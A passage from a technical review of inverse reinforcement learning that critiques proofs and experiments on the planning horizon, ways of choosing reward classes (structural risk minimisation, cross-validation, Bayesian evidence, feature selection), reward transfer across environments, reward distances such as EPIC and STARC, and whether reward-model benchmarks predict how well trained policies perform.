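$$r(s)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V(s')$$

gives $\pi$ exactly the value $V$, so $\pi$ is optimal. If the rewards exceed a size limit, dividing them all by the same number fixes that without changing the policy. A full table of state rewards can therefore explain the same policies at 0.2 as at 0.99.

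The idea does work for some restricted classes. In the earlier example, a walker can stop at a café one step away or go on to a park five steps away. If the café is worth exactly 1 and the park at most 3, a perfectly optimal walker with a discount factor below about 0.76 always chooses the café. With a higher discount factor, either choice can be optimal, depending on the park's value. Something similar may happen with a linear reward on a few features, as in the maximum-entropy experiments, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how many policies their features allowed at each horizon.

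### Other gaps in the proof

The step from policy error to reward error shows only that *some* reward close to the true one is compatible with the estimated policy, and the algorithm may return a different reward. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the error of the single reward an algorithm picks may differ from the distance between the feasible sets, and they offer the maximum-entropy experiments as reassurance.

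The policy error is always zero in their setting. They estimate the expert's action in each state as the one recorded most often, and leave unvisited states blank. The proof counts only wrong actions as errors, and the estimate never contains one because a deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state. The true reward is compatible with any such sample, however small. But 100 random draws from 100 states miss about 37 of them, and the policy error does not include these missed states.

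Another problem is that the proof changes its limit on the penalty for rejected actions. It starts with $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma_0)$, which uses the expert's discount factor, and later substitutes the smaller $R_{\max}/(1-\hat\gamma)$. With the original limit and a class of constant size, the whole bound is linear in $1/(1-\hat\gamma)$, so it is lowest at $\hat\gamma=0$ or $\hat\gamma=\gamma_0$, never in between.

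The other problem is that, as the number of samples $N$ grows, the estimation term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ in the main text but grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$ in the appendix. With 100 samples, the appendix's term is 100 times the theorem's. The appendix applies the concentration inequality correctly to its stated assumption that changing any one sample could change the error by the full limit. The paper argues that the larger errors become less likely as $N$ grows, but the formula already holds the probability fixed.

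### What the experiments show on their own

In four kinds of small grid world, lowering the discount factor made the learned policy agree with the expert's in more states. The main evidence for this is the comparison with the error at 0.99. The location of the best discount factor is less informative, because the search covered only values below 0.99.

The linear-programming results may partly reflect how the algorithm treats missing data. While fitting the reward, it sets the transitions out of every unvisited state to zero, as if the episode ended there, but planning with the finished reward doesn't end episodes this way. This mismatch is small when the discount factor is low, because what happens after the next state then carries little weight, and it grows as the discount factor rises. An algorithm that handled unvisited states differently might gain less from a short horizon. Xu and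 colleagues also removed the usual penalty on the size of the reward to isolate the effect of the horizon, so the experiments don't show whether a short horizon still helps when the reward is regularised.

The maximum-entropy results have a more serious confound. In these experiments, Xu and colleagues set the horizon as a number of steps, with a true value of 20, rather than as a discount factor. They generated new demonstrations for each horizon, keeping the total number of recorded states roughly constant. With 100 recorded states, a horizon of 20 gets five trajectories and a horizon of 5 gets twenty, each from its own random start. Shorter horizons therefore came with more varied data, which could improve the results by itself. The researchers chose this design because cutting long recordings into pieces slightly underrepresents their final states, but someone with a fixed set of recordings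 can't generate new ones for each horizon.

The theorem is also about lost value, while the experiments count wrong actions, the kind of measure that Arora and Doshi criticise.

A more modest explanation remains. The horizon affects which reward an algorithm picks from the many that fit the data, and how that reward extends to unvisited states. This is close to Xu and colleagues' extrapolation account for very small samples, and it doesn't require the policy class to shrink.

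A policy can also be more expert-like without the reward being more accurate. Suppose the walker is soft-optimal with a discount factor of 0.95, and the park has a reward of 3 for her. An observer who fits a reward using a discount factor of 0.7 can reproduce her choices perfectly, but only by inflating the park's reward to 12.3. If the park moves to one step away, she chooses it 87% of the time, while the fitted reward and discount factor predict more than 99.9%.

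### Learning the discount factor with the reward

Xu and colleagues conclude that IRL should learn the reward and the horizon together. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, but their aim is to recover the reward that several experts share when each has an unknown discount factor. In their example, some intensive care doctors take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others, perhaps because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

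Work by Cao and colleagues and by Rolland and colleagues showed that two sufficiently different experts can determine the reward up to a constant if the discount factors are known. If the discount factors are unknown, the set of feasible rewards is larger. Yao and colleagues prove that, under the maximum-entropy model with wrong discount factors, either no reward reproduces the experts' policies or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true reward.

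Simply adding the discount factors to the existing algorithms doesn't work. Linear programming can assign the same discount factor to two experts who behave differently, and no reward can then account for the difference between them. Yao and colleagues therefore first find the states and actions where some reward makes each expert's choice strictly better, then maximise the smallest advantage over those cases. An outer search tries different discount factors, using Bayesian optimisation because the computation needed for a full grid search grows exponentially with the number of experts. For maximum-entropy IRL, they show that maximising the likelihood is no longer equivalent to matching the experts' feature totals, so it may not reproduce their policies. They developed a second algorithm for this case.

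In their experiments with more than two experts, a reward that fitted every expert existed for only a small range of discount factors, so both the reward and the discount factors were often identifiable in practice. This depends on the assumption that the experts share a reward. With one expert, one environment and an unrestricted reward table, every discount factor can fit equally well, so the value that does best on held-out data is a useful setting for the algorithm, not an estimate of the expert's patience.

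## Choosing the reward class from the data

The discount factor is one of several settings that control overfitting. A designer also has to decide how many features to include, how flexible a network to use and how strongly to penalise large rewards, usually without knowing the approximation error of any candidate class. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method from statistical learning theory to choose the reward class and the reward together. More familiar alternatives are held-out demonstrations, Bayesian model comparison and automatic feature selection.

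### Structural risk minimisation

The designer lists several reward classes, preferably nested so that each contains the one before, such as polynomials of increasing degree. For each class, the method finds the reward that best fits the demonstrations and adds a penalty for the size of the class to that reward's fitting error. It then keeps the class with the smallest total.

The measure of fit uses a property of optimal policies. Suppose the expert's policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, such as the gains of a controller. If the policy maximises the return under a reward $r$, the gradient of the return with respect to $\theta$ is zero. Qu and colleagues estimate $\theta$ by maximum likelihood and then estimate the gradient from each trajectory $i$:

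$$g_i(r)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,r(s_k^i,a_k^i).$$

The first factor is the direction in which $\theta$ must move to make the recorded action more likely, and the second is the reward that followed the action. In the experiment, the *empirical risk* of $r$ is the average length of $g_i(r)$ over the $M$ trajectories. Computing it requires no planning, so comparing reward classes takes little computation by the standards of IRL.

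The penalty is twice an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of these gradient lengths. For linear rewards with $q$ groups of features, it is

$$2R(\mathcal F)=\frac{2B}{\sqrt M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,G_t\sum_{p=1}^{q}\Phi_p(k),$$

where $B$ bounds the weights, $G_t$ is the largest length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ at step $t$, and $\Phi_p(k)$ is the largest length of feature group $p$ at step $k$. (One formula in the paper has a factor of 1/2 here, but the paper's own definitions give 2.)

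With 50 steps, $\gamma=0.9$, and all these bounds equal to 1, each feature group adds 26 to the penalty with 1,000 trajectories and 2.6 with 100,000. Adding a group is worthwhile only if it lowers the average gradient length by more than this increase, so the method picks small classes when there are few trajectories.

The guarantee is about the expected gradient length of the selected reward $\hat r$. For rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$ and $C$ candidate classes, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

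$$\mathbb E\lVert g(\hat r)\rVert\le\min_{j,\;r\in\mathcal F_j}\Big\{\mathbb E\lVert g(r)\rVert+4R(\mathcal F_j)\Big\}+3R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_t\rVert\sqrt{\frac{\log(4(C+1)/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

The selected reward is therefore nearly as good as the best compromise between fit and size. Considering many classes loosens the bound only slightly, since going from 5 to 50 raises its last term by 16% at 95% confidence. The bound assumes the policy parameters are known, but the method estimates them from the same demonstrations.

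### The linear-quadratic test

Qu and colleagues tested the method on a linear-quadratic control task, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the reward is minus a quadratic cost on both. They trained a linear controller for 60 episodes and recorded 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps from random starting states. The five candidate classes were nested:

| Class | Terms in the reward |
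|---|---|
| 1 | State and action variables |
| 2 | Class 1 plus second-order terms in the state |
| 3 | Class 2 plus second-order terms in the action |
| 4 | Class 3 plus third-order terms in the state |
| 5 | Class 4 plus third-order terms in the action |

Class 3 is the smallest class that contains the true reward. Averaged over 50 trials, the empirical risk decreased until class 3 and then hardly changed, while the penalty kept rising, so their sum was lowest at class 3. The method chose class 3 in most individual trials and occasionally chose class 1 or 2.

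This shows that the method can work when one of the candidates is exactly right and the designer knows the form of the expert's policy. Qu and colleagues expect the method to choose smaller classes when there is less data, but they reported selection results for only one dataset size. They also didn't compare the method with cross-validation or train new policies on the selected rewards. The choice of class could also depend on the units, because expressing a feature in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its share of the penalty by 100.

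### Why low risk does not mean recovery

A zero gradient is necessary for optimality, but many wrong rewards also satisfy this condition. For example, if an expert chooses $a$ over $b$ 70% of the time and $\theta$ is her log-odds of choosing $a$, each choice of $a$ contributes $0.3\,r(a)$ to the gradient and each choice of $b$ contributes $-0.7\,r(b)$. The expected gradient is therefore $0.21\,[r(a)-r(b)]$, which is zero for every constant reward. If she is soft-optimal with $\beta=1$, her true reward difference is 0.85 and the expected gradient is 0.18, so a constant reward scores better on this criterion than the true one. The criterion suits an expert who maximises plain return among policies of a fixed form, such as linear controllers with a set amount of noise.

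Averaging the lengths of the gradients causes a further problem, because lengths can't cancel as positive and negative gradients do. Even a reward with an expected gradient of zero has a positive empirical risk because single trajectories are noisy. In the example with two actions, the average length for non-negative rewards is $0.21\,[r(a)+r(b)]$. If the two rewards have to sum to 1, every candidate has a risk of 0.21, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

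Qu and colleagues constrain the weights of linear rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward and fixes the scale. It also excludes the negation of each reward, which would otherwise be accepted because the gradient is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. However, the designer must know the sign of every weight in advance. The constraint rules out valid quadratic costs that have negative weights on products of different state variables.

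Some uninformative rewards are still possible. If each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, equal weights give a constant reward, which has an expected gradient of zero. A feature that the expert can't influence, such as the weather, also has an expected gradient of zero and can receive all the weight. The five polynomial classes contain no constant feature, so the experiment didn't test the method on this problem.

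### Held-out likelihood

Cross-validation is the standard alternative. The designer splits the demonstrations into, say, five parts, fits each class on four, and measures the log-likelihood of the fifth. The designer repeats this until each part has been held out once, then picks the class with the highest average log-likelihood and refits it on all the data. Comparing five classes this way takes 25 fits, and each fit may involve solving many planning problems.

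*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) used this kind of validation to model nine mice in a task where the rewarded choice changed over time. Each mouse completed at least seven sessions of about 87 trials. The researchers used test-set likelihood on the pooled data to choose how many past trials, from one to five, to include in the state. They then tried two to five reward functions, fitting each mouse separately, starting from the pooled solution, with five-fold cross-validation. Fitting to pooled data first helps when each animal provides few trials, but if the pool includes trials that later serve as test data, the individual scores will be slightly too good.

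Small differences between reward classes take many observations to detect. If an expert chooses $a$ 70% of the time, a class that predicts 70% has an average log-likelihood per choice only 0.022 natural-log units higher than a class that predicts 60%. With 100 held-out choices, the worse class scores higher about one time in six, and the expected difference reaches two standard errors only at about 350 choices.

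How the designer splits the data also matters. Xu and colleagues validated the discount factor on a random 20% of individual state-action pairs. If a designer did the same with trips of 20 turns, almost every held-out turn would come from a trip that also had turns in the training data. If the driver hurried on only some trips, a reward class with a separate weight for each trip would predict the held-out turns well but have no weight for a new trip. The designer should therefore hold out whole trips to test predictions for new trips, and whole drivers to test predictions for new drivers.

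Even when the training and test data are properly separated, held-out likelihood measures only how well a reward predicts demonstrated behavior. In Vaidheeswaran and colleagues' Arctic shipping data, the inferred reward with the best held-out likelihood was unreliable for training new agents.

### Bayesian model evidence

Bayesian comparison uses all the demonstrations for fitting. It computes the *evidence* for each class, which is the likelihood of the data $D$ averaged over the prior on rewards in that class:

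$$p(D\mid\mathcal R)=\int p(D\mid r)\,p(r\mid\mathcal R)\,dr.$$

A large reward class spreads its prior over many rewards, most of which predict the data badly, so averaging the likelihood over the prior penalizes large classes.

The earlier comparison of a reward table with a single shared parameter, both fitted to 500 choices across 100 states, shows how strong this penalty can be. For a typical sample, the maximum log-likelihood is −246 for the table and −305 for the shared parameter. With a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on every choice probability, the log evidence is −343 for the table and −308 for the shared parameter, which favours the smaller class by about $10^{15}$ to 1.

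The evidence (marginal likelihood) for a reward class depends on the prior over its parameters. If the data determine a parameter precisely, making its prior ten times as wide hardly changes the predictions but divides the evidence by about ten. Widening the priors of 100 such parameters this way divides it by about $10^{100}$. A designer who picks wide priors for convenience may therefore reject a large class that predicts well.

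Estimating the evidence, $p(D)$, also takes a lot of computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that common sampling methods can leave it out because they use only the relative probabilities of rewards. A designer who wants to compare reward classes has to estimate it separately. Sampling alone is slow because the standard algorithm in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) solves the whole decision problem again for every sampled reward.

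A related approach treats the number of reward functions as unknown. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) groups trajectories by expert type with a Chinese restaurant process, a prior under which each trajectory either joins an existing group, more often a large one, or starts a new one. Computation grows with the numbers of trajectories and groups, so the sampler runs in parallel. In simulated worlds with two or three types of expert, recovery of each type's reward was limited by how well the features distinguished the types, however well the sampler worked.

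### Automatic feature selection

In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) start with a list of candidate features and keep only the most promising. For $d$ state variables, the candidates are the variables and all their pairwise products, including squares, which makes $d+d(d+1)/2$ features. Matching the expert's average for every candidate feature also matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

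The selection rule relies on the maximum-entropy model, in which the log-probability of a trajectory is its total reward minus a constant. Features that belong in the reward should therefore correlate with that log-probability. The method estimates how common each state is in the demonstrations, multiplies these densities along each trajectory, and ranks every feature by how well it alone predicts the logarithm of the product. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of candidate features, because the ranking involves no planning.

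The researchers then fitted rewards to 100 or 200 trajectories per task and trained policies on them. Higher scores are better:

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| *Policy trained on the true reward* | −157 | 500 | −74 |

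Using all the candidate features worked on two tasks but failed on CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations caused the failure. That may be only part of the explanation, since CartPole's four state variables give only 14 candidate features, and there were 200 trajectories. Even where the scores were similar, the selected features led to behaviour closer to the expert's, as measured by how often the policies visited different states.

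A follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), adds third-order terms and estimates the probability of moving from one state to the next. To reduce overfitting, it uses cross-validation and adds deliberately poor trajectories with low probability labels. On each of four simulated robots, the selected rewards had 10 to 20 parameters and led to higher scores than two adversarial methods, whose reward networks had 609. The margin over the better adversarial method was large for Walker2D (3,108 against 1,856) but small for Half-Cheetah (5,514 against 5,264). On Half-Cheetah, the learned and true rewards had a correlation of 0.78 across 150 trajectories.

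Ranking features one at a time can miss features that matter together. Suppose the log-probability is the difference between two standardised features whose correlation is 0.95. Together they explain all of its variance, but each alone explains only 2.5%. The method can also miss whatever the expert keeps constant. If she holds a cup upright in every demonstration, the cup's angle never varies, so it can't correlate with the log-probability. The method can also select features the expert doesn't care about, because some trajectories are common for reasons unrelated to preference, such as where they start.

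### Building features from simpler ones

Nonparametric methods construct new features instead of choosing from a fixed list. FIRL, an early algorithm by Levine and colleagues (2010), uses regression trees and quadratic programming. The trees divide states according to simple given features, and each combination of these features can become a feature of the reward. For a commuter who dislikes hills only in the rain, a tree could split first on rain and then on slope, producing the feature "steep and wet".

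According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, FIRL performs well in problems with discrete states, but it needs hand-made component features, doesn't suit continuous states, and works only if logical combinations can express the reward. *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a Bayesian successor that puts an Indian buffet process prior on the combinations, so the data determine their number. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) describes this as closer to selecting features than to learning them, because the component features are still given in advance.

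The large number of possible combinations also causes overfitting. Twenty yes-or-no features give 760 combinations of two conditions, and more than three billion of any length. Some of these will fit a small sample by accident, so the algorithm needs a prior or a stopping rule that favours short combinations. Neither can recover a preference that depends on something missing from the original features.

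### What validation in one environment misses

We can use held-out demonstrations to detect a reward that has fitted noise, but not to distinguish rewards that predict the same behaviour in the environment where we recorded the demonstrations. In the footbridge example with $\beta=1$, the true reward for reaching the office and the shaped reward that only penalised waiting both predict that the commuter crosses the bridge 63% of the time when she is in front of it. Their held-out likelihoods are equal however many trips we record.

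After the bridge closes and the ferry opens, the true reward predicts that she waits for the ferry 63% of the time, while the shaped reward predicts 14%. About 13 recorded decisions are enough to separate the two rewards by two standard errors. A few demonstrations from a changed environment can therefore be more useful for telling rewards apart than any number from the original one.

Villin and colleagues measured how large the difference can be. They gave each method 100 expert trajectories from randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, then trained policies on the learned rewards in 1,000 environments that the methods had not seen. Methods that could use several environments had ten to choose from. Rewards transferred poorly between every pair of the ten in one kind of set, and to varying degrees in the other. The scores are the largest loss of true value in any unseen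 environment, multiplied by 100:

| Source of the demonstrations | Uniformly diverse set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Actively chosen environments, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| All ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One environment, policy copied directly | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned from a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy. Villin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss that helps explain this. One part of the bound shrinks with more demonstrations. The other part depends on aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect on behaviour in any of the old ones. More demonstrations from the old environments can't reduce this second part. These results are for small environments with linear rewards and a known temperature, and larger problems would require approximate planning.

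A test environment can be useful even if the task can't be completed in it. From a set of 100 random mazes, the active method often chose ones with unreachable goals. The expert wandered randomly in those mazes, which showed that all the reachable squares had the same reward.

But the change in environment must also affect behaviour. In Tran and colleagues' navigation and driving tasks, ordinary trajectories already covered the features that mattered, so those tasks could not clearly test transfer. In their recommender system, copying the policy performed competitively before the change but worse after it, so a ranking based on the original environment would have been misleading.

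If no expert data exist for the new environment, the result also depends on how the designer resolved the ambiguity in the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the transferred reward is defined only after one fixes a normalisation. It recommends taking the target environment into account while learning from the source environment.

### Distances between rewards

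Training a new policy for every candidate reward and every test environment is expensive. If the true reward is known, as in a simulation, one can compare it with the learned reward directly. The comparison has to ignore potential shaping. EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, first converts each reward to

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

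where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. This removes the shaping terms. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two converted rewards, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

The formula needs rewards for transitions that may never happen. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid. It has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. A learned reward may be arbitrary or undefined on the rest. A later distance, DARD, relies on more realistic transitions but is still sensitive to missing ones. The paper introduces SRRD, a distance designed to tolerate sparse samples. Under SRRD, rewards inferred from the same agent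 came out more alike, and rewards from different agents less alike, than under earlier distances. This supports using SRRD to identify agents by their rewards, but it doesn't show that SRRD predicts how well a retrained policy will perform.

STARC distances use the environment's actual dynamics. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that they give both upper and lower bounds on the difference in performance, whereas EPIC gives only an upper bound. *STARC* (2023) compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between the distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and between 0.856 and 0.873 for two versions of STARC. Even the highest correlation leaves about a quarter of the variation in the loss unexplained. The STARC versions also require value functions,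 and Nyanhongo and colleagues say that finding these can take about as much computation as the policy training that such distances are meant to avoid.

A STARC distance depends on the dynamics, so a good result in one environment may not hold in another. The distance between the true and shaped rewards is 0 when the footbridge is open. In the environment with the closed bridge and the ferry, it is about 0.41 (using values under a random policy to remove the shaping), close to the distance of 0.5 between unrelated rewards.

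### Do these scores predict retrained policies?

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) argues for evaluating a learned reward without retraining a policy. It scores the reward by how closely its ranking of trajectories agrees with the true reward's ranking, because this covers all the trajectories, not just the highest-ranked ones. Training a policy also required too many resources in the environments the paper studied.

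The weakness of this approach is that a policy optimiser searches for the highest-ranked trajectories. Suppose a learned reward ranks 1,000 trajectories correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are then in the wrong order, so Kendall's rank correlation is 0.996. A policy trained on this reward could still produce the worst trajectory.

The most direct recent evidence comes from language models, whose reward models usually learn from human preferences between answers instead of from demonstrations. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts results in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Accuracy predicted the results of training a policy on the reward less fully, because those results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model were trained from the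 same base model.

*R-Align* (2026) found a weaker relationship for reward models that write out a rationale before judging. On one benchmark, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained with it was only 0.366, compared with 0.947 for a score that also checked the rationale. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%. Such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation, so accuracy may still separate good reward models from bad ones. It was much less useful for choosing among good ones, which designers usually have to do at the end.

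*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Its benchmark tests whether reward models reflect individual users' preferences. Scores on it correlated significantly better than scores on other benchmarks with results from both best-of-N sampling and policy training.
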